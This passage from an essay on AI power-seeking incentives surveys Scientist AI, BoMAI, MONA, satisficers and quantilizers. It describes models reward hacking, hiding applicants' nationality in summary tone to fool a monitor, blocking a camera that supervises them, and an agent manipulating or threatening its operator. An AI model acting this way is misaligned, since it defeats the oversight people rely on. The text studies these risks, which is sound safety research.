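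An appendix partly deals with this by bounding each band separately. In its simplest case, the errors of the predictors in a band are equally likely to point in any of d directions, of which m matter for the harm. The harmful directions contain m/d of the squared error on average. The probability that they contain a fraction v or more, where v is above that average, is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), with b = m/d

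With 1,000 directions, ten of them harmful, and a danger level of v = 0.1, the estimate is about 4 × 10⁻³². It fails if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes, because a band then contains many networks with such errors. Bengio and colleagues note that the argument could fail in this way.

They expect C_bad to be small because training receives no signal about consequences, so it can favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size. The steering experiments on emergent misalignment are a reason for caution, because they suggest that one simple internal cause can produce many coordinated errors. Scientist AI would not start from the kind of model used in those experiments, but it would learn from records of what people have said, and training might build similar internal directions.

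Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not prove it. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them would reveal little about the loss bands where a trained predictor ends up.

### Which parts are proved

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
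| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad limits what training does | Proved |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| The network approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The network learns what factual statements mean from data that are mostly claims | Assumed |
| The guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact posterior | Assumed |

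A weaker result doesn't require C_bad to be small. If the network approaches the posterior, and the guardrail is adequate when it uses the posterior, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computing power. But this doesn't cover a network that developers deploy before it reaches the posterior.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the dataset contains no sign of some hazard, a predictor that fails to predict it can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, a deliberately biased prior or dataset, and several predictors interacting. The argument also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

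### Hidden goals and unstated knowledge

To predict what a power-seeking agent will do, a network has to compute how such an agent could gain power. Critics of systems like this worry that a goal-directed process could form inside the network and shape its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the process would cause serious harm only by making the guardrail repeatedly underestimate danger. They expect this coordinated pattern of errors to be rare, and training doesn't reward it.

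The reply is a good argument against the idea that training would push the network towards such a process. It is a weaker argument against such a process arising by accident, because in that case it depends entirely on C_bad and R_shell being small.

A related objection is that the network might contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a network might detect from vibrations in the corridor that the robot's door is about to jam, yet give a reassuring answer about the attendant's access. The Explainer is meant to make such omissions harder. It has to state the facts an answer relies on, and the probabilities of these facts feed into the prediction, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss.

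Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may represent things that no available statement expresses. They point out that withheld information is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors on questions about harm, which the bound covers. Their argument removes the need to know everything the network represents, but it relies on the same two unmeasured numbers.

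### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a manager asks a predictor how likely a robot is to be switched off tomorrow, and the higher the forecast, the more likely the manager is to switch the robot off. If the actual probability after a forecast of p is 0.1 + 0.8p, then 50 per cent is the only forecast that is still correct once the manager has read it.

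Forecasters often receive a quadratic penalty: (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot influence the event does best by reporting its true probability. Here the forecaster can influence it:

| Forecast | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
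| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The one forecast that comes true has the highest expected penalty. A system trained to minimise the penalty would forecast 0 or 100 per cent, because either extreme makes the manager's behaviour easier to predict.

A different proper scoring rule would not solve the problem in general. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p when forecasts have no effect, and let f(p) be the actual probability after a forecast of p. If p is self-consistent, so that f(p) = p, a small change in the forecast changes the expected score at the rate G′(p) × f′(p). For a smooth, strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, so its slope is zero at no more than one point. At any other self-consistent forecast, the system can raise its expected score by moving its forecast slightly up or down, provided the forecast has some influence on the outcome. With the quadratic penalty, the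 slope is zero at 50 per cent, but in this example the forecast influences the outcome so strongly that 50 per cent is the worst forecast.

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle has no stake in what its answers cause, because it is rewarded as if nobody had read them. The manager could build one by hiding one forecast in a hundred, chosen at random, and scoring only the hidden ones. If the robot has a 20 per cent chance of being switched off when the manager sees no forecast, the oracle's best answer is 20 per cent.

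This method makes predictions less accurate when people read them. Once the manager reads "20 per cent", the actual probability is 26 per cent. An error of six percentage points may be tolerable for one robot, but it could be much larger for a forecast that a whole market acts on. Hiding one answer also helps less if many copies of the system answer the same question, because people can still read the others. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar method for Scientist AI, in which the system makes predictions for an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

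In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues instead treat releasing a forecast as an intervention. They require the network to estimate how likely the event is if the system announces a forecast of q. For the robot, the correct estimate is 0.1 + 0.8q. Separate code then looks for a value of q that equals the network's estimate, and finds 50 per cent. Training doesn't score the network on what happens after the announcement, so it gives the network no incentive to distort the forecast.

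More than one forecast may be self-consistent, meaning correct once announced. If the manager switches the robot off nine times in ten after any forecast above 50 per cent, and one time in ten otherwise, then 10 and 90 per cent are both self-consistent. The code has to pick one, and its choice largely determines whether the robot is switched off. Bengio and colleagues require the code to follow explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. If the manager reacts in the opposite way, no forecast is self-consistent, and the code releases one that comes as close as possible. In this example, even the closest forecast is wrong by about 40 percentage points.

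### Criticism and the lack of a prototype

In *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critic objects that the proposal neglects what would happen if it succeeded, and expects it to run into the same kinds of alignment failures as agentic AI. The critic also doubts that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper largely avoids the objection about self-modeling, because its predictor models the effects of its own announcements. The objection about success is stronger, because the theorem doesn't apply to much of what people might do with a very accurate predictor. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the idea is more compatible with agency than people had realized, and blamed this partly on how he had presented it.

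Experiments cannot yet settle these disputes. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, but the research that LawZero listed in November 2026 included no results from a trained version. The one experiment on the list tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their activations in ways that resemble some training methods. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained, which would make tests of its honesty harder to trust.

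The project has money and computing power. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA for training core components at scale, and in September LawZero (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Those products may not meet the theorem's conditions. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and that one of its vice-presidents envisions building LawZero's methods into other companies' systems. If LawZero adapted an existing language model, training would no longer start from a random network. R_shell would then have to describe models that had already learned to imitate people,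 and the argument that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks would not apply to them. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting a language model as an experiment, to test whether their training makes it safer and better at reasoning.

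## Does shallow search or a short horizon remove the incentive?

A predictor like Scientist AI is meant to have no preferences about the consequences of its answers. A more modest restriction lets a system pursue rewards but makes it short-sighted, through either a short horizon or shallow search. A short horizon changes the objective, because rewards beyond a certain point do not count. Shallow search keeps the objective the same but limits how far ahead the system looks for ways to achieve it. Seeking power usually means giving up some reward now for more later, so a short horizon can remove the incentive, whereas shallow search leaves it in place and can only prevent the system from discovering it.

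### How quickly power pays for itself

Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for one step while it acquires a resource, and then earn m per step. Over H steps, the first plan earns H and the second earns m(H − 1), so acquiring the resource is better if

m(H − 1) > H

If the task has no end and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, the plan that skips the resource is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the plan that acquires it first is worth γm/(1 − γ). Acquiring the resource is then better if γ is greater than 1/m.

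| Earnings per step with the resource (m) | Shortest horizon at which acquiring it is better | Discount factor above which acquiring it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 steps | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 4 steps | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 12 steps | 0.91 |
| 1.01 | 102 steps | 0.99 |

A ten-step horizon therefore removes the incentive to acquire a resource that raises earnings by a tenth, but not one that doubles them. Slow acquisition helps the designer because it lengthens the horizon needed to create the incentive. If the resource takes k steps to acquire, H must be greater than km/(m − 1), so a resource that triples earnings but takes five steps to acquire is worth acquiring only if the horizon is at least eight steps.

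The delivery robot needs very little foresight to have an incentive to shut the door. Suppose the attendant is coming and the robot counts parcels over a fixed number of rounds, without discounting. If it counts only the current round, it delivers. If it counts two rounds, it delivers one parcel whether it does so now or shuts the door first and delivers next round. If it counts three, shutting the door yields 1.9 parcels on average and delivering now yields 1, so it shuts the door. With discounting and no fixed end, it shuts the door at any discount factor above about 0.53.

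A short horizon removes the incentive to seek power only if the agent can't acquire power and benefit from it in time. How long that takes can change while the horizon stays the same. Carlsmith's agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to hack into extra computers, but if it could rent them in ten seconds, it might have enough time to benefit from them.

### A discount factor of zero

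At the extreme, an agent with a discount factor of zero counts only the next reward. Turner and colleagues consider this case in their small world with a dead end and two rooms. If the rewards of all the places are independent and follow the same distribution, the entrances to the two rooms are equally likely to have the higher reward. Going left is therefore as likely to be best for this agent as going right, even though the right-hand room offers more options.

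One can follow the preference as it grows from zero. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and compare the right-hand room with the dead end. The agent collects the entrance's reward once and then settles in the better of the two places inside. Going right beats the dead end with probability

1/2 + γ/6

The figure is 50 per cent at γ = 0, 58 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 65 per cent at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 67 per cent as γ approaches 1. The tendency has no threshold in this example, so it is nearly as strong in a slightly short-sighted agent as in a fully far-sighted one.

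The theorem about keeping options open holds at any discount factor, as Thorstad notes in restating it. But the theorem allows a tie, and there is one here when the discount factor is zero.

The tie also depends on the rewards being independent. Designers often add rewards for progress, such as points for a full battery or for money in an account. An agent that counts only the next reward would then gather charge or money for its own sake.

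### Planners that know only some of their options

A shallow planner considers only some of its options, but Turner argues that the theorems can still apply to it. Suppose the planner knows how to bring about some of the available outcome lotteries and tends to choose the better ones among those it knows. If the power-seeking lotteries it knows contain enough copies of the others it knows, it still favours power under most versions of its goal, regardless of the plans it has never thought of.

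This is a reasonable model of a planner with broad but incomplete knowledge. If the planner knows just a few reliable ways of staying on, most versions of its goal will favour them.

The argument fails if the limit falls mainly on the plans that need power. If keeping the attendant out takes three moves and the robot considers only two-move sequences, it will not consider any plan that keeps the attendant out. The argument also fails if the planner knows its ordinary options precisely but has only a rough idea of what it could do with power. The power-seeking lotteries are then all gambles, so none of them is a copy of an ordinary option with a certain outcome.

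Both failures are likely in practice, because gaining power often takes many steps and leads to unfamiliar situations, though they protect people only while the planner stays weak. The robot that considers two moves still has an objective that favours staying on, and a faster processor might let it consider three. But a robot whose objective counts only the current round would use the same processor to deliver this round's parcel more reliably.

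### A learned value estimate in place of search

Many planners look only a few steps ahead and then use a learned estimate of how good the resulting situation is. If V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, a planner that looks one step ahead picks the action with the highest

reward now + γV(s′)

If V is exactly right, this one-step search finds the same actions as an unlimited search, because V already includes everything that comes later.

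Suppose the attendant is coming and the delivery robot looks one round ahead. Delivering earns 1, and being off afterwards has a value of 0. Shutting the door earns nothing, but being on next round has a value of 9, or 8.1 after discounting, so the robot shuts the door. It would do this even if it had learned its value estimates from a robot that always delivers and never resists. Being on would then be worth 5.3, or about 4.7 after discounting, which is still more than 1. The estimates only have to reflect that a robot delivers parcels when it is on and not when it is off.

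Chess engines work this way. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the strongest ones combine search with neural networks that estimate the value of a position. Stockfish 16, for example, uses a network trained on the evaluations of an earlier version.

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, shows what such an estimate can contain. Its training rewarded only game results, so capturing a piece earned nothing in itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used differences in piece counts to predict the program's value estimates at many points in training. Piece counts began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, before subtler factors such as king safety, and after 128,000 steps the piece weights were close to the values beginners are taught. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) instead used piece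 counts to predict the results of AlphaZero's games. With a pawn worth 1, this gave values of 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

Material in chess is useful only within the game, but it helps with winning in most positions, so AlphaZero learned to value something like a convergent instrumental goal. A program that values material in this way will take an undefended queen even if it looks only one move ahead, although the win this makes possible may be forty moves away.

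*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes work by Ruoss and colleagues in which a network that imitated a strong engine's evaluations played at grandmaster level without explicit search. So limiting a system's search does little to shorten its effective horizon if its evaluations come from long games or from a system that searched deeply.

Designers can avoid this by also shortening the period the estimate covers. If the robot's V counts only the next round's parcel, being on has a value of 1. Shutting the door is then worth 0.9, so the robot delivers instead.

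### An agent whose episode ends when the door opens

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. In each episode, the agent chooses actions only for that episode's reward. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

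BoMAI could affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until all the episode's rewards are fixed. Power outside the room would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, presented BoMAI as the first reinforcement learning algorithm its authors knew of that becomes indifferent to outside power in the limit.

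This neatly solves the problem of choosing a horizon. The designers don't have to estimate how quickly power increases reward, because the door ensures that power outside the room can't increase reward within the episode. Power inside the room can still help BoMAI. It loses its remaining rewards if the operator leaves early, so it has an incentive to persuade the operator to stay.

BoMAI also has to learn that outside power is useless to it. It might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all its experience equally well. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the memory.

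Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the agent's prior, its initial weighting of possible models of the world. The prior penalises models for the memory they use during an episode, but not between episodes. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a model's weight by a number β below 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs ten more cells starts with 10⁻²⁰ times the weight. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra memory.

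They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models in which outside events caused by its actions cannot affect its current rewards. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration, while consulting the mentor less and less. These results rest on two main assumptions:

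- Prior support: a correct model of the world is among those BoMAI considers from the start, and so is a correct model of the mentor's behaviour.
- Space requirements: every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous kind of belief uses more memory than a correct model.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the second. They looked at successful neural networks for ten simple control tasks and found that tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot on rough ground. This is weak support, since the width also depends on the programmers' choices and none of the tasks had an inside and an outside. They call it a proof of concept and suggest testing environments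 where one strictly contains another.

The guarantee also applies only eventually, and the theorem gives no date. Before then, the case for safety is informal.

A perfectly short-sighted BoMAI would have no incentive to consider what its advice does after the door opens. It earns reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with deception by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This defence works against an open threat, but less well if the operator follows a harmful instruction without recognising it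 as harmful.

### When an outer loop restores a long horizon

BoMAI's designers control exactly what the agent maximises. In ordinary machine learning, people often select among trained systems as well, and this selection can have a longer horizon than the training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

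| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the agent's current reward by 0.5 and increases its reward at the next step by 1, so it raises the total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. When the researchers trained such agents with a standard algorithm, the agents nearly always defected.

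The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and each agent's discount factor of zero stayed the same. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5, so selection favoured the cooperators, and large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation is harmless here, but the same process would favour an agent that gives up reward now to gain power that increases its reward later.

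Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step, so a longer timescale was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to collect the higher reward that follows cooperation.

Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake without any outer loop. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so cooperating usually earns it 0 and defecting −0.5. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

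Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of an agent's investment goes to whichever agent comes next. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

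It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in topics they read about and leave if they dislike what they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and made some types of user leave faster. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, so tests on weaker systems would not have revealed it. The researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so it cannot show how large the effect would be on a real website.

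A company can create such an outer loop by accident, for example by training its recommender only on the next click but keeping whichever version has the most users after three months.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

An agent that counts only immediate reward is usually not much use, because most valuable tasks take many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. (Farquhar had earlier worked on path-specific objectives.) At each step, the agent maximises

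immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. If the delivery robot shuts the door on the attendant, it earns nothing for the parcels it could deliver later. It earns approval only if the overseer thinks shutting the door was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. An ordinarily trained agent can have this incentive for all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look good.

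Researchers tested MONA on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

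In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It praised the low debt of a Welsh applicant who spent nearly all her income, but warned of an extremely low margin when an English applicant had the same finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in the application barely affected its accuracy.

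The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to power-seeking, because the agent can disable its own supervision. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in a second box. Each step reduces the reward by only 0.01, so twenty extra steps would subtract 0.2, while the second box would add 1. The MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

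These experiments show that shortening the horizon can remove an incentive to prepare for later gains, even when the overseer would not have noticed the preparation. None of them gave an agent a chance to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

A drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good plans the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go, this restriction would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, however, the overseer cannot tell whether a baffling plan with a high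 score is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They thought the method might become necessary for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, which may be hard for a very capable system. The method also removes only an incentive created by training. A model that already tends to pursue long-term goals, perhaps from imitating people, may continue to do so.

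Approval brings back the long horizon if it depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job, and its result was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in its summaries again, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Judging a plan before seeing its results is safer, but it makes the approval less accurate.

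In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested how well MONA works with an imperfect, automated overseer. Heath first checked the original project's published data for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With perfect approval, the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple statistical models that had learned to judge actions from examples. The best of these runs also had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

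An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about safety. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most runs used a single random seed and all were short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

The learned overseer also needed examples in which someone had already identified the hack, because it scored each action by the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. MONA is supposed to work without such examples. A harder test would train the overseer only on people's judgements of which actions seem useful, and then check whether the agent learns the task without learning to block the camera.

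## Does optimising less hard remove the incentive?

Under MONA and BoMAI, the agent still maximises whatever reward it counts. Another approach keeps the full horizon but has the agent aim for less than the maximum, in the hope that it won't need extreme actions to get a decent result. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of the options a trusted source, such as a careful person, might choose. Developers of language models often use a looser method, penalising a model for departing from a reference policy.

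Suppose the delivery robot accepts any policy worth at least a target number of parcels and picks among the acceptable ones at random. Of its nine tables, "deliver, but shut the door when the attendant comes" is worth 9, "always deliver" is worth 5.3, and "deliver, but wait when the attendant comes" is worth 4.7. The other six are worth about half a parcel or nothing. With a target of 6, only the first table is acceptable, so the robot acts exactly like a maximiser. With a target of 5, it no longer needs to keep the attendant out, but it still does so half the time, because it is as likely to pick the first table as the harmless second one. With a target of 4, it keeps the attendant out a third of the time, and lowering the target to zero doesn't change that.

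### Two fruits against one

Turner illustrates the general pattern with a robot that chooses between a cherry, an apple and a banana. Let the cherry stand for shutting down, and the other two fruits for two ways of staying on. If the fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders:

| Target | Orders that favour the apple or banana | Ties | Orders that favour the cherry | Average chance of apple or banana |
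|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

With a target of 7, only the best fruit is good enough. With a target of 3, the best two are good enough, so the robot never picks the cherry if it is worth 0, and picks it half the time otherwise. Turner and Tadepalli use the same numbers, but they state in a caption that two thirds of the orders favour the pair when the target is 3. The correct figure is one third, and the rest are tied. Their theorem still holds because it compares the orders that favour the pair with those that favour the cherry, and no orders favour the cherry at this target.

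The last column never changes because a satisficer chooses only by what the fruits are worth. If the cherry and the apple swap values, the robot's chances of picking them swap too. Each fruit's chance therefore averages one third over all six orders.

The tendency towards power remains for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the set of options has the symmetry that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires. The rule can maximise expected utility, minimise it, or take the best of a few random draws. It can also toss a coin between two such rules, since the mixture still depends only on expected utilities. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. The theorem would also cover a version of these agents that chose by expected value alone.

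The theorem is about choosing between outcomes. An agent that picks its moves at random usually doesn't survive in Pac-Man, because survival takes many correct moves in a row. But if it picks a final outcome at random and then works out how to reach it, it usually does survive, since most outcomes require getting past the first ghost. So if a weak optimiser is safe because it lacks the skill to plan well, lowering the target of a competent planner would not have the same effect.

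### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximiser for some goal can expect to do at least as well by that goal as a satisficer in the same position, so a satisficer that can rewrite its own code has becoming a maximiser as one way to reach its target. This may be the easiest way, since the satisficer can leave the details to its successor.

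A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer may have to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and so expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. To reach her target, Sally has to rewrite herself as a maximiser, unless she can choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it. Even then, she would need to choose the maximiser's strategy.

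Other commenters asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its target would change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would still be an acceptable action. That is true, but it may be one of thousands, and Armstrong gave no reason why the agent would prefer it. Becoming a maximiser is necessary only if the target is higher than the agent can expect from its own later choices. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless someone programs them exceedingly well, but this is too strong for modest targets. A satisficer with a modest target could still be dangerous. One commenter pointed out that it might build a resource-gathering helper that carries on after the target has been met.

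Part of the disagreement was about definitions. A satisficer that needs an expected value of 9 paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject it. But this second agent is an ordinary maximiser with a capped utility function. It has the same problem as Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, because it can always use more resources to become slightly surer of its total.

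### The quantilizer's bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a probability for each plan, such as the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to their original probabilities.

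Let γ(x) be the source's probability of plan x, and c(x) the harm the plan would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q. Its own probability p(x) for any plan is therefore at most γ(x)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

Σ p(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(x)c(x)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its source. If the source picks a disastrous plan once in a million times and q is 0.001, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 1,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous or what kind of disaster to look for.

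The bound also partly answers Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the source would hardly ever build a maximiser, the quantilizer will seldom build one either.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates two more of Taylor's results. A strategy that makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the source does can't match the quantilizer's guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that plan. Among strategies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

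One can use the bound to choose q. Suppose the utilities of the source's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the source's expected harm, on the same scale, is k. The top fraction q has an average utility of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer guarantees at least

1 − q/2 − k/q

The guarantee is highest when q = √(2k). If a disaster means a loss of 100 and the source causes one with probability one in a million, k is 0.0001 and the best q is about 0.014. The guarantee is then about 0.99, compared with 0.5 for copying the source. If k is 0.5 or more, copying the source is best.

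The guarantee fails if plans can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Carey explains that copying the source is then the only safe option. A large hidden benefit in one plan can offset a large hidden harm in another in the source's average, but the quantilizer may keep only the harmful plan.

### Why a trusted source escapes the theorem

Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers only when the source gives every option the same probability. A trusted source usually doesn't. Suppose it picks the cherry 98 per cent of the time, and the apple and the banana 1 per cent each. Swapping the values of the cherry and the apple no longer swaps the quantilizer's chances of picking them, because the source still favours the cherry. The chance that the quantilizer picks the apple or the banana is:

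| q | Cherry worth most | Cherry in the middle | Cherry worth least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When q is 0.5, the quantilizer favours the cherry whatever the fruits are worth. When q is 0.01, it picks the same fruit as a maximiser, so two thirds of the orders again favour the apple or the banana. The source protects people only if q is well above the probability it gives to the options that need power.

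Changing q doesn't change the robot's goal. If it values the apple most, staying on serves that goal as well at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.01. Quantilizing makes the robot less likely to act on the incentive to stay on, but doesn't change the incentive. How much less likely depends on the source of its actions. Human behaviour is an imperfect source, because people also collect money and avoid being killed.

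### When useful plans are rare

The bound compares the quantilizer with everything the source might do, most of which may be useless. Suppose the source again picks a harmful plan one time in a million, but only one in 1,000 of its plans is useful, including all the harmful ones. A useful plan is then harmful one time in 1,000, even before the quantilizer selects for quality. If the owner wants a plan from the best 1 per cent of the useful ones, the chance of harm can reach one in 10.

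This agrees with Taylor's bound, because the best 1 per cent of one-thousandth of the plans is 0.00001 of the source. But an owner could accidentally make q this small by running a cautious quantilizer, discarding each useless plan and asking again until a useful one appears. This effectively lowers q without changing the setting.

Long tasks make useful plans rarer still. Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, imagines an agent that has to place N bricks in a row to complete a tower while a clumsy operator stands by. At each step it places a normal brick or a wobbly one, each with probability 1/4, or does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it instead presses a button that kills the operator and places a normal brick. Training keeps only the random sequences that complete the tower.

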